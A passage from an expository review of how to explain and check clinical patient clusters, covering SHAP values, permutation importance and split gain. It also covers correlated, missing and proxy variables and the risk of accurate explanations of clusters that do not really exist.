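The constant is 0.42 − 1.68 = −1.26, which is also the average score. Adding the three credits to it gives 6.54, so the patient belongs firmly to cluster 1. The patient's squared distances to the two centres are 1.73 and 8.27, which also differ by 6.54.

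This patient's creatinine is one standard deviation above the mean, while their heart rate is only half a standard deviation above it. Heart rate still gets twice the credit because the two cluster centres are much farther apart on heart rate than on creatinine. A variable's credit depends on both how far the patient's value is from the mean and how much the partition depends on that variable.

Each variable's importance score is the average of its absolute credits over all patients, which here equals $2|m_{1j} - m_{2j}|$ times the patients' average distance from the mean. That average distance tends to be similar for all standardised variables (about 0.8 if they follow a bell curve), so the scores rank the variables by the gap between the cluster centres, which is 1.5 for lactate, 1.2 for heart rate and 0.3 for creatinine. A table of standardised cluster means would show the same order without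 a surrogate. The surrogate and its scores only become useful with other clustering methods, or with too many clusters to compare every pair of centres.

The comparison group is a choice too. The credits above compare the patient with the average of everyone. A doctor who wants to know why the patient is in cluster 1 rather than cluster 2 could instead compare the patient with the members of cluster 2, by replacing the overall means with centre 2. Lactate then gets 7.5, heart rate 2.16 and creatinine 0.66. Heart rate's credit nearly doubles, although the patient and the clustering are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that credits like these are meaningful only relative to such choices, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices.

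### Scaling enters the credits squared

Suppose a researcher multiplies one variable by a constant c before clustering, and every patient stays in the same cluster. The gap between the centres on that variable grows by a factor of c, and so does the patient's distance from the mean. The credit is the product of the two, so it grows by a factor of c². Tripling creatinine in the example raises its credit from 0.6 to 5.4, which moves it from a distant third to just behind lactate without adding any information about the patients.

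The choice between standardisation and min-max scaling can change a variable's credits in the k-means score. For example, a yes/no variable that is "yes" for half of the patients has a range of 2 standard deviations, while a blood value with a few extreme results might have a range of 8. Min-max scaling divides by the range, so compared with standardisation it stretches the yes/no variable by a factor of 4 relative to the blood value. This makes the yes/no variable's credits 16 times as large relative to the blood value's.

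Rescaling a variable has a less direct effect on a surrogate that learns only from the cluster labels. If the assignments stay the same, a decision tree trained on the labels will split the patients the same way whether or not creatinine is tripled, and its ranking won't change. But stretching a variable usually moves some patients to other clusters, because it gives the variable more weight in k-means. The surrogate then learns a partition that depends more on that variable. Either way, a variable's high rank partly reflects how the researchers prepared the data.

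Lundberg, Erion and Lee regard the choice of units as one of the hardest problems in clustering. To avoid it, they train a model to predict an outcome such as survival, compute SHAP values for it, and cluster patients on those values. This solves the problem because the values all share the units of the model's output. However, the method needs an outcome to predict, so it answers a different question from the one most phenotype studies start with.

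### From thousands of values to one ranking

The usual global score for variable j is the mean absolute SHAP value:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_j^{(i)}|$$

The absolute value is necessary because each variable's positive and negative credits otherwise cancel out exactly, at least when the variables are independent and all patients serve as the reference. With several clusters, researchers often compute a variable's mean absolute credit for each cluster and stack these means in a single bar, as Lin and Fukuyama do.

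A variable's mean absolute SHAP value over all patients depends on both how strongly it affects the patients it matters for and how many of them there are. In the heart valve data, one small cluster consisted of patients with failing kidneys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a cluster has 25 of 581 patients, and that creatinine adds 4 to the log-odds of membership for those 25 but shifts the log-odds by only 0.1 for everyone else. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.27. A variable that moves every patient's log-odds by 0.5 in either direction ranks above it, even though creatinine defines the cluster. Averaging over the scores of all six clusters would push creatinine down further. Among the 25 members alone, creatinine would rank first by a wide margin, so ranking variables separately for the members of each cluster is a useful precaution that takes little extra work.

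A beeswarm plot also helps, because it shows the individual values that the average hides. Each row is a variable, and the rows are in order of their total absolute SHAP value. Each dot is one patient. Its horizontal position is the SHAP value, its colour shows whether the measurement itself was low (usually blue) or high (usually red), and dots pile up where many patients have similar values. There are a few patterns to look for:

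- Red dots on the right and blue dots on the left mean that high values push patients towards this cluster. The reverse colouring means that low values do.
- A thick pile at 0 with a thin tail on one side means that the variable matters a lot for a few patients and hardly at all for the rest.
- Red and blue mixed on the same side suggest that the effect depends on other variables, or that it isn't a simple matter of high or low.

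Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, drew a beeswarm plot for a model of mortality among 14,407 Americans. Many laboratory values ranked low overall but had long right tails on the plot, meaning they could dominate the prediction for particular people. The plot covered one output, the risk of death. A partition with six clusters needs six plots, and a paper that prints only one should identify the cluster.

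Each patient has one dot in every row of the plot, but nothing connects a patient's dots, so a reader can't tell whether the patients with a large contribution from lactate are the same ones with a large contribution from heart rate.

### Permutation importance and split gain

Two other importance scores are common in the clinical papers. Permutation importance is how much worse the classifier performs after one variable's values are shuffled among the patients, which breaks the variable's link to the labels. Split gain, which applies only to tree models, is the total reduction in training error from all the splits on a variable. A related score counts those splits.

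Lundberg, Erion and Lee show what can go wrong with gain by altering the fever and cough model. Model A is the original. In model B, a cough adds 10 points to the output, with or without fever, so cough now matters more than fever and the tree splits on it first. The scores below use the model's own outputs as the true labels.

| Score | Model A: fever | Model A: cough | Model B: fever | Model B: cough |
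|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Split gain (fall in squared error) | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Cough is more important in model B than in model A, but its gain falls from 800 to 625, below that of fever, because gain is biased towards variables the tree uses last. In model A, the two symptoms are interchangeable, but cough has twice the gain because it is lower in the tree. Ranking variables by the default gain score of boosted trees can therefore give a different order from ranking them by SHAP values, for reasons unrelated to the patients. With hundreds of trees, the effect of position partly averages out, but it may not disappear.

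Permutation importance avoids that problem, but it has no sign and depends on the performance measure. For example, the smallest cluster in Zawadzki and Parvaneh's heart valve study has 13 of 581 patients. If a single variable identified that cluster, shuffling the variable could misclassify the 13 members and about 13 others who receive their values. Overall accuracy would fall by at most 4.5 percentage points, but balanced accuracy, which weights the six clusters equally, would fall by roughly 17 points. The same variable could therefore rank near the bottom by overall accuracy and near the top by balanced accuracy.

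SHAP values also don't measure whether the classifier is right, because they describe its output and are computed without the labels. A surrogate that misclassifies half of a cluster still has a complete set of SHAP values for it, whereas its permutation importance on held-out patients would tend to be small.

### A test with known answers

Importance rankings are hard to check on real patient clusters because the variables that truly define the clusters are unknown. In an August 2026 benchmark, Connor and colleagues instead generated 120 artificial datasets, each with 500 records and between 10 and 100 variables, and planted a pattern in two, three or four of the variables. Depending on the pattern, these variables were all high or all low, correlated with each other, or switched together between high and low. The pattern covered 80% of the records, and the rest were noise.

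Connor and colleagues then treated each pattern as a cluster, trained a one-versus-rest random forest, and ranked the variables by permutation importance. They measured the share of planted variables that ranked at the top, counting only the top four places when there were four planted variables. The average share ranged from 0.875 to 1.0 across pattern types and stayed high as the number of irrelevant variables grew. For the hardest four-variable patterns, 0.875 means that 35 of 40 planted variables ranked in the top four. This good result supports using a surrogate to shortlist variables.

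They also measured the margin between the lowest-scoring planted variable and the highest-scoring irrelevant one. The average margin was between 0.06 and 0.30 with two planted variables and between 0.013 and 0.029 with three. With four, it went as low as 0.0012, which is less than one record in 500 if the score is accuracy. This is probably because, when four variables carry the signal, the forest can still use the other three after one is shuffled. So the bar chart usually shows no visible drop where the real variables end, and the cut-off in a reported "top ten" is the researchers' choice.

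The ranking also didn't show which variables act together. Two variables that rise and fall together can produce the same pair of bars as two that are each high on their own. Lin and Fukuyama show a stronger version of this in a simulation of 1,500 cases with ten variables, of which only the first two had a built-in role. One of the three classes combined cases where the first variable was high and the second low with cases where the reverse was true. All three classifiers correctly ranked these two variables at the top, but the bars didn't show that the class contained two opposite groups. Lin and Fukuyama found the groups only by clustering the SHAP values. A k-means cluster can't include two opposite corners like these without the space between them, but a cluster from a hierarchical or merged partition can.

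For tree models, Lundberg, Erion and Lee offer SHAP interaction values, which separate what a variable contributes alone from what it contributes in combination. In the original fever and cough model, the 60 points split into 20 for fever, 20 for cough and 20 for having both. These values cover pairs of variables, but 26 variables form 325 pairs per cluster, again more than most readers will look at.

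The benchmark was easy in some respects. The planted patterns were strong, and the variables were otherwise independent. Patient data are messier, so the method will probably be less accurate on a hospital table than it was on the benchmark.

### Do SHAP scores measure relevance?

Some computer scientists, the best known being Marques-Silva and Huang in *Explainability is Not a Game*, reject SHAP scores as a measure of importance altogether. Marques-Silva and Huang call a variable relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a minimal set of variables whose values, once fixed, guarantee that prediction. They then construct models in which an irrelevant variable gets a nonzero SHAP score and the relevant one gets zero.

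*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model with two yes/no variables. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. When both are 1, the first variable alone determines the output. The average output is 0.75. Knowing only the first variable raises the expected output to 1, and knowing only the second raises it to 1.25. The first variable's credit is therefore +0.25 if it is learned first and −0.25 if it is learned second, which averages to 0. The second variable gets all of the 0.25 difference between the output and the average.

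Marques-Silva and Huang also checked every yes/no function of four variables. More than 99% had at least one of the mismatches on their list, though none showed the complete reversal, where every relevant variable scores 0 and every irrelevant one doesn't. They name two causes, one of which is that SHAP uses the numerical values of the classes. Patient cluster numbers are arbitrary, so a surrogate that predicted the cluster number itself, as if cluster 3 were three times cluster 1, would have meaningless SHAP values. Computing separate scores for each cluster avoids that particular mistake.

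In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) locate the fault in what v(S) measures, not in Shapley's rule. They replace the expected output with a test in which v(S) is 1 if fixing the variables in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 if it doesn't. Irrelevant variables then always score 0. They compared the resulting rankings with those from the SHAP software on a scale where 1 means the same top variables in the same order. The average agreement was 0.84 for a dataset with four variables but close to 0 for images of handwritten digits. They summarise this as essentially no correlation, which is fair for the larger datasets but too strong for the smallest.

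A second, more general objection comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing on certain questions, such as whether slightly raising a variable would raise the output. This applies to any method that scores each term of an additive model separately and whose credits add up to the output minus the average output. The reason is that the credits also depend on how the model behaves for cases far from the patient in question.

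Suppose a surrogate model puts patients in cluster 1 whenever their lactate is above 3, and 30% of patients are in the cluster. A patient with a lactate of 9 gets a credit of 0.7 for lactate. The model's output would be the same at 8, 6 or 4, so a small change in lactate would not affect the assignment. The credit is large because this patient differs from most others, and it doesn't measure how sensitive the assignment is to lactate. The theorem does not apply to linear models, including the two-cluster k-means score above. Boosted trees are not linear, but Bilodeau and colleagues state their conditions in terms that fit neural networks more closely.

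The usual reply is that a SHAP value explains less than its critics expect. According to *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), it explains a prediction in contrast to a set of reference cases, and has no obvious interpretation as advice on what to change. In the two-variable example, the SHAP values explain why the output is 1 when the average is 0.75. It's not absurd to credit the second variable for this, since cases with a 1 there do have higher outputs on average. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, are aware of this reply and answer that the method's early proponents promised a credit of 0 for any variable without influence on the prediction, which does not hold in the paper's examples.

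Whether they do depends on the meaning of "influence". The second variable has no influence on this case as long as the first stays at 1, but it does influence the model as a whole. The formal property behind the promise covers only variables that never change the output for anyone. The critics are right that many readers take the promise to be about influence on the individual case. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) also calls the interpretation of Shapley values as importance measures ambiguous.

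Researchers studying patient clusters often want to know only how a cluster's members differ from the average patient in ways that affect the classifier's output. SHAP values show this reasonably well, at least while the variables are roughly independent. They are poor at showing what would move a patient to another cluster. For that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model many times with altered inputs. With k-means, the calculation is even simpler. The patient in the worked example has a score of 6.54, and each standard deviation of lactate contributes 3.0, so lactate alone would have to fall by 2.2 standard deviations, to just below average, to put the patient in cluster 2. Heart rate alone would have to fall by 2.7, to an extremely low value, and creatinine alone by 10.9, which is impossible in practice.

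## Correlated, missing and proxy variables

The calculations so far have mostly treated variables as independent, but clinical measurements rarely are. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, pH measures how acidic the blood is, and the base deficit estimates how much acid the blood has had to neutralise. In a patient in shock, the three usually change together, so they carry much the same information. How importance is divided among them depends on choices that a bar chart of the scores doesn't show.

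### Filling in the unknown values

A SHAP calculation can use either of two rules to fill in the measurements it treats as unknown. The all-patients rule, used in the examples so far, draws the values from everyone in the dataset (called marginal or interventional in the technical literature). The similar-patients rule draws them only from patients who resemble the patient being explained on the known variables (conditional or observational).

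The all-patients rule can create patients who cannot exist. Suppose a patient has a blood pressure of 80/50. To find the expected output when only the systolic pressure is known, the software keeps the 80 and fills in diastolic pressures from other patients. One of them has 160/95, so the classifier scores a patient with 80/95, whose pressure is higher between heartbeats than during them. The training data contained no such patient, so the score is an arbitrary result of how the classifier fitted the real ones.

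The similar-patients rule avoids impossible patients but can credit a variable that the classifier never uses. Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, describe a model that decides treatment by sex alone, in a population where men are more often eligible for surgery. Suppose half of the patients are men, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women are eligible. The model outputs 1 for men and 0 for women, so the average is 0.5. For an eligible man, learning only that he is eligible raises the expected output to 0.8, because 80% of eligible patients are men. Averaged over the two orders in which sex and eligibility can be learned, eligibility gets a credit of 0.15 and sex gets 0.35. Under the all-patients rule, sex gets the full 0.5 and eligibility gets nothing. Someone checking this model for sex bias with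 the similar-patients rule would think it fairer than it is.

The same thing happens with lactate and pH. Suppose half of the patients have both high lactate and low pH, and the other half have neither. Several surrogates can give the first half a probability of 1 for cluster 1 and the other half 0, without error. The credits for a patient with both abnormalities are as follows.

| What the surrogate checks | All patients: lactate | All patients: pH | Similar patients: lactate | Similar patients: pH |
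|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| pH only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Whether either is abnormal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The three surrogates agree on every real patient. They differ only on patients with one abnormality, and no such patients exist. The all-patients rule gives the surrogates different importance scores because it evaluates them on these imaginary patients, while the similar-patients rule gives them all the same scores.

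Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice depends on the application. A different rule worked better in each of their two examples, credit risk and biological discovery. Others think one rule is generally right. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the all-patients rule for almost all uses, because the alternative confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the similar-patients rule for risk management, to avoid the impossible cases. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also favors the all-patients rule and calls the similar-patients rule causally unsound.

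Ter-Minassian and colleagues point out that even the all-patients rule gives credits that depend on the cohort's averages as well as the model. But the all-patients values are much simpler to estimate, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). With 26 variables, hardly any two patients are alike on more than a few of them, so the similar-patients rule needs a statistical model of how the variables are related. In *Corr-SHAP*, El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026) used a multivariate bell curve for this and tested it on diabetes and heart disease data with 8 and 13 variables. A bell curve is a rough fit for yes/no variables such as a diagnosis.

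For patient clusters, neither rule shows which variables the clustering used, which is what most readers want to know. Suppose k-means received both lactate and pH and weighted them equally, but the surrogate learned to use only lactate. The all-patients rule then gives pH a score of 0, which is correct for the surrogate but wrong for the clustering. The similar-patients rule gives lactate and pH equal credit, but it would do the same if only the surrogate had received pH. Sarpong and Commey's advice to name the rule in the paper is sensible, since readers can't tell from the plot which one was used.

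### Duplicates gain weight and lose rank

Correlated variables have opposite effects on the clustering and the importance ranking. In k-means, each column adds its squared difference to the squared distance, so three copies of one measurement count three times. Suppose a patient matches centre 1 on heart rate but differs from it by 1 standard deviation on lactate, and matches centre 2 on lactate but differs from it by 1.5 standard deviations on heart rate. The squared distances are 1 and 2.25, so the patient joins cluster 1. With three copies of lactate, they are 3 and 2.25, so the patient joins cluster 2.

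Strongly correlated measurements have nearly the same effect as exact copies. If lactate, base deficit and pH (with its sign reversed) have pairwise correlations of 0.8, the variance along their shared direction is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, compared with 1 for a standardised variable uncorrelated with the others. K-means reduces its error most by splitting patients along the direction in which they vary most, so these three measurements will tend to determine the split.

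A tree surrogate, however, can reproduce the labels using only one of the copies. In a random forest, each split is limited to a random selection of the variables, so some trees use one copy and some another, and the importance is divided among the copies. The numbers below are invented, and the cluster labels stay the same to keep the comparison simple.

| | Lactate once | Lactate three times |
|---|---|---|
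| Weight of lactate in the k-means distance | 1 | 3 |
| Importance score of each lactate column | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Importance score of consciousness level | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First in the ranking | Lactate | Consciousness level |

The partition now depends more on lactate than before, but the chart suggests that it depends mainly on consciousness. Permutation importance can hide the duplicates' influence even more, because the forest can still use the other two copies when one is shuffled.

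This dilution comes from the surrogate. In the exact k-means calculation of the previous section, a variable's credit depends only on the cluster centres and the patient's value for that variable, so three copies would each get full credit and take up three places in the ranking. The ranking would be repetitive, but it would describe the clustering correctly.

How the credit is divided also depends on the type of tree model. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), boosted trees concentrate the credit on whichever correlated variable they happen to split on first, while random forests spread it more evenly. In the paper's basic formula for boosted trees, the variable used first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times as much. With boosted trees, lactate may therefore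 stay in first place while pH, which is almost as informative, looks irrelevant.

*A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) shows how far rankings can differ between models. In a heart attack example, Salih and colleagues trained four types of model on 1,500 people from the UK Biobank, a large British research database, using ten variables, several of them correlated. The models had comparable accuracy, but body mass index ranked third in the boosted trees, seventh in a support vector machine, and last in both the decision tree and the logistic regression. Salih and colleagues point out that a variable strongly associated with the outcome can get a low score because another variable has already accounted for its effect.

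### Importance for a whole group

One remedy is to score overlapping variables as a group. For SHAP values, researchers add up each patient's credits across the group, then average the absolute values of these sums over all patients. If a patient's credits are 0.5 for lactate, 0.4 for pH and −0.1 for base deficit, the group's credit is 0.8. Taking absolute values before adding would give 1.0. For permutation importance, researchers shuffle the three columns together, so that each patient receives another patient's values for all three. In the table above, the lactate group would score 0.9 and return to first place.

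Caraker and colleagues prove that when some variables are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to its model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. They recommend giving up completeness by training 25 or more models, averaging the SHAP values, and reporting a tie between variables that the data cannot separate. *Characterizing the Contribution of Dependent Features in XAI Methods* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2025) reorders the ranking by repeatedly removing the top variable and retraining the model. Its test case was telling men from women with nine heart measurements from MRI scans.

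Grouping has limits because someone has to choose the groups, and variables in different groups can still be correlated. *Physiologic phenotypes in blunt thoracic aortic injury* lists systolic blood pressure, lactate and heart rate as dominant drivers and describes them as variables of perfusion (blood supply) and metabolism. All of these change together in shock, so credit would still be split arbitrarily between a "perfusion" group and a "metabolism" group. Large groups also tend to score higher. Ten unrelated variables with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05 each reach about 0.16 as a group if their SHAP values follow a bell curve, which is more than a single variable with 0.1. A group score also doesn't show which of blood pressure, lactate and heart rate a hospital should measure.

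Grouping correlated variables corrects only the importance ranking. The three acid measurements still count three times in the clustering. Researchers have to change this before they cluster, for instance by dividing each of three nearly identical variables by √3 so that together they count about as much as one. *Identification and validation of clinical phenotypes in Staphylococcus aureus bloodstream infection* took the simpler approach of dropping one variable from each highly correlated pair, which left 62. Whether the extra weight is a mistake depends on the purpose of the clustering. A researcher may want acid–base disturbance to count heavily, but should choose that deliberately rather than let it depend on how many related measurements the laboratory reports.

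### How care gets into the record

A second problem is that a variable may reflect something other than what its name suggests. Such a proxy variable can predict cluster membership well yet provide little information about disease.

Missing values most often arise from clinicians' decisions about which tests to order. A lactate value exists only if a clinician thought lactate worth measuring. Some researchers store unmeasured values as −1, and Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that the column then shows exactly who was tested. In their small example, two patients have lactates of 4.2 and 1.1, and two untested patients are coded −1. The k-means distance between the untested patients and the patient with the normal result is 2.1, which is less than the 3.1 between the two tested patients. If the untested patients end up in a cluster of their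 own, the surrogate will rank lactate highly and the beeswarm plot will show low lactate pushing patients into that cluster, although nobody measured their lactate.

Filling in missing values with the median doesn't solve the problem of missing data. If 40% of patients lack a test, they all get the same value, which makes them artificially similar. Better methods estimate each missing value from the patient's other results, but they don't remove the problem entirely. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a neural network to make these estimates and reports that its prediction model still had partial access to the pattern of who was measured.

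Restricting the study to patients with complete records creates a different bias, because it selects sicker patients, who have more data. *Hidden in plain sight* compared patients by ASA class, the grade of general health that anaesthetists assign before an operation. Patients in classes 2, 3 and 4 had laboratory results on 1.47, 3.38 and 5.05 times as many days as those in class 1, after adjustment for age, diagnosis, procedure and other factors.

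Adjusting for patients' contact with the health system can reverse a finding. Xian, Smoller and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised characterization of 100,272 EHR patients identifies high-risk groups and comorbidities*, first found that women were diagnosed earlier than men in almost every category of disease. Women also had more visits, averaging 100 against 86 for men. After adjustment for number of visits and age at first visit, the timing of diagnosis still differed between women and men for 204 conditions, and women were diagnosed later in 140 of them.

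Hospitals differ in what they measure, too. In *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, more than 20% of values were missing for 13 of 29 variables in Stockholm, 8 in Oxford and 5 in Oslo. The same was true of 21 variables in the American data that the phenotypes came from. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* lists limited resources and doctors' attitudes to uncertainty among the reasons test ordering varies.

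Staff also vary in what they record. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies*, based on the working practices of clinics, data scientists and health departments, found that some clinicians were uncomfortable asking patients about their social circumstances and that the forms had no standard fields for the answers. A cluster of patients "without housing problems" might therefore include patients who were never asked about housing.

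Researchers can leave columns for drugs or procedures out of a clustering. *Predictive performance of the SOFA 2.0 score for in-hospital mortality*, a study of heat stroke, excluded mechanical ventilation, drugs that support the circulation and kidney replacement therapy from its clustering. But treatment also changes the other measurements. A systolic pressure of 110 in a patient on a drug that raises blood pressure doesn't mean the same as 110 in a patient without it, and removing the drug column makes the two patients look more alike.

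### Four examples from Oxford and Chelsea

Parsons and colleagues, whose decision trees for heart failure and stroke patients appeared earlier, deliberately looked for such problems and describe four.

The simplest example is blood sodium, which a surrogate tree used to divide heart failure patients. The ranking showed only that sodium separated the groups. Low sodium is a recognised warning sign in heart failure, so a reader could easily have assumed the split was biological. A clinician had to point out that hospitals measure sodium routinely, and Parsons and colleagues concluded that the split was probably due to a bias in the data. Some of their encodings recorded only whether a test was present, so the tree may well have split patients by whether they had a sodium result, not by their sodium level.

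Among the heart failure patients in Oxford, one of six clusters consisted of people with no blood tests in the period studied. The difference was real, but it took clinical knowledge to see that someone in acute heart failure would almost certainly have had blood taken. The researchers looked further and found that many of these patients appeared to have come in for day-case procedures such as a heart MRI. They removed these patients from the study and clustered the rest again, this time into three groups. Sodium and the missing blood tests could identify the same patients, though the paper doesn't connect them.

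In the Oxford stroke data, the tree used a procedure code for radiology that covered one body area or took less than 20 minutes. The code describes how the hospital recorded a scan, and a clinician judged it irrelevant to the type of stroke. The researchers deleted it and built more meaningful variables from other codes. For example, they combined a general code for a CT scan with codes for the arteries examined into a variable called "computed tomography angiography of cerebral vessels". Most of the variables in the new tree were built this way.

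The fourth case is a hypothetical example from their methods. BNP is a hormone that the heart releases under strain, and many hospitals have replaced the BNP test with one for a related fragment, NT-proBNP. A clustering algorithm could put everyone admitted before the change in one cluster. The feature-importance ranking would then have a heart failure test at the top, which looks reasonable, and only someone who knew when the laboratory switched tests would recognise that the cluster reflects admission date.

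Parsons and colleagues call this kind of cleaning somewhat subjective and warn that removing a variable can introduce bias. If researchers keep deleting variables until the clusters look clinical, that appearance is a result of their choices. Reporting the reason for each deletion, and the partition before and after, at least lets readers judge. Deleting a single column may also achieve little, because a patient without a sodium result usually lacks potassium and creatinine results too.

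### What a ranking cannot rule out

In three of the four cases, something about the variable looked odd to a clinician. When a variable looks natural, the ranking alone can't reveal a problem. Suppose two hospitals have similar patients, but one's analyser reads potassium 0.3 mmol/L too high. If this helps to separate the clusters, potassium will rank highly, with the same score as if the patients truly differed, because an importance score measures only how much the surrogate relies on a column, regardless of how its values arose.

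Shahin and colleagues conclude that comparing hospitals can refute a set of assumptions about biology but can't establish it. They construct two hospitals where an algorithm flags patients at high risk of sepsis. In the first version, 30% of patients at one hospital and 70% at the other have sepsis, the flag is right for 90% of patients, and sepsis is equally deadly at both. Mortality among flagged patients is then 67.6% at the first hospital and 77.3% at the second, because more of the first hospital's flags are false alarms. In the second version, the flag is always right and the hospitals differ in how well their patients do. Both versions produce exactly the same data. Agreement between hospitals doesn't prove shared biology either, since differences in patients and in care can cancel out.

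When every patient gets a test, such as a blood count or a basic metabolic panel (which includes sodium), the presence of a result doesn't reflect a clinician's decision to order the test. Clusters built only from these tests are easier to interpret, although differences between the hospitals' patients or analysers remain.

Missing variables can also make SHAP values misleading. A patient's SHAP values always add up to the model's output for that patient minus its average output, so SHAP divides the entire difference among the variables the model received. If hospital explains most of a partition but the table has no hospital column, SHAP assigns the importance to recorded variables that differ between hospitals.

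*Multifactorial assessment of Parkinson's disease course and outcomes using trajectory modeling* shows the same mechanism in a regression model. The study grouped patients by how their symptoms developed over time. Pesticide exposure was associated with higher odds of belonging to one of the groups, but adding the study site to the model reduced the odds ratio from 4.2 to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. Exposure was much more common at one of the sites, so it had partly been a proxy for the site. It's still possible that pesticides matter and that the site was a proxy for them. The groups themselves hardly changed, which suggests that the explanation of a group can be confounded even if the group is not.

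In a larger example, Xian and colleagues used a model to turn each patient's diagnoses and procedures into a numerical summary, without any information on age or sex, and then divided the patients into 70 clusters. The clusters still followed age and sex closely, and a separate model could estimate patients' ages from their conditions with an average error of about seven years. A ranking of diagnoses for one of these clusters might put hypertension and osteoarthritis at the top, but it could not include age.

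### Ways to test for a proxy

One test is to remove the suspicious variable and cluster again. Retraining only the surrogate isn't enough, because the old labels still reflect the variable's influence. A low ARI between the old and new partitions suggests that the clusters depended on the variable. In *Clinical phenotypes and risk stratification for limb-threatening outcomes in acute compartment syndrome*, removing three treatment variables left an ARI of only 0.203. An unstable partition changes whatever is removed, so it helps to compare this ARI with the one obtained by removing the same number of unremarkable variables. It's also better to remove a whole group of correlated variables, because any that remain will supply much of the same information.

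Researchers can also check whether the cluster labels predict the hospital, the year or the scanner. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* tested whether the proportions of patients from each scanner and each dataset differed between the clusters, and did the same for sex and age. With thousands of patients, such tests can flag trivial differences, so the size of the effect is more useful. For example, if 60% of patients come from hospital A, always guessing A is right 60% of the time. If knowing the cluster raises this to 62%, the hospital hardly matters, but if it raises it to 90%, the clusters are close to being hospital labels. Researchers can then train a classifier to predict the hospital from the clustering variables, and look more closely at any variable that ranks highly for both hospital and cluster.

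How researchers measure the association can change their conclusion. Xian and colleagues plotted their patients on a two-axis map and named age as the main driver of the first axis. Age has the largest F-statistic, which divides each factor's contribution by its number of parameters. But site, with 11 parameters, accounts for nearly twice as much of the variation as age (a sum of squares of 6.8 million against 3.5 million). Site also has the largest sum of squares on the second axis, which they link to sex. This raises the concern that the map reflects differences between hospitals, although the sites may recruit different kinds of patients and the axes are not the clusters.

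A cluster strongly linked to site may reflect biology as well as the scanner. *A linked independent component analysis framework for characterizing site-effect patterns* separated brain scans from many centres into underlying patterns. Some patterns mostly reflected the scanner and its settings, and others mixed site effects with biology. Participants' average age ranged from 8 years at one centre to 39 at another, so a cluster that follows the scanner in data like these might also follow age.

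The third test is to repeat the analysis within a single hospital, so that differences between hospitals can't explain the result. In the potassium example, the split would disappear, because all patients at one hospital share the same analyser. *A Replicable NeuroMark Template for Whole-Brain SPECT Reveals Data-Driven Perfusion Networks* compared people with schizophrenia from 12 clinics with healthy controls from only one, then repeated the comparison at the clinic that had both. The group differences there correlated at 0.85 with those from the full data. With clusters, researchers can compare the cluster profiles within each hospital or cluster each hospital's patients separately. In the sepsis study, clusters formed separately in Stockholm, Oslo and Oxford agreed poorly with the original phenotypes (ARI 0.21 to 0.27), though differences in missing data are only one possible reason.

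A single-centre study passes this test automatically, but its clusters may still reflect equipment or practice, because these also change within a hospital. The ECMO researchers, for example, had only one centre but could attribute a cluster to the make of pump. In such studies, calendar year and device can replace hospital in all three tests, if the dataset includes them.

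## Accurate surrogates of groups that do not exist

The checks for proxy variables assume that there are groups to explain, which is not always true. K-means returns clusters even when the data contain no groups, and a surrogate classifier can reproduce those clusters and rank the variables behind them about as well as it would for real groups.

### One variable, one bell curve

Suppose 200 patients have a single standardised blood value that follows one normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. K-means with k = 2 cuts the patients near 0, into two clusters of about 100. The upper half of a normal distribution has a mean of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-2/\pi}$, about 0.60. The lower half is its mirror image, with a mean of −0.80. An ordinary t-test divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

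$$t = \frac{0.80 - (-0.80)}{0.60\sqrt{1/100 + 1/100}} \approx 19$$

A t-statistic of about 2 usually counts as significant. Here it is 19, which corresponds to a p-value below $10^{-40}$, even though the algorithm made the two groups by cutting a bell curve in half.

A surrogate decision tree with one question ("is the value above 0?") exactly reproduces the labels it was trained on. If it is trained on 160 patients, it will usually classify the other 40 correctly too, because it can only misplace patients very close to the cut. The tree's output is 1 or 0 and averages 0.5, so the variable gets a SHAP value of +0.5 or −0.5 for every patient. Shuffling the variable lowers the accuracy from 100% to about 50%. A paper could therefore truthfully report two clusters, perfect fidelity and one decisive variable, even though the groups do not exist.

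The silhouette doesn't show that the groups aren't real either. It averages about 0.55 in this example, higher than in most of the clinical studies described so far. With k = 3, the same patients would fall into low, middle and high clusters of about 27%, 46% and 27%, which would also be easy to name.

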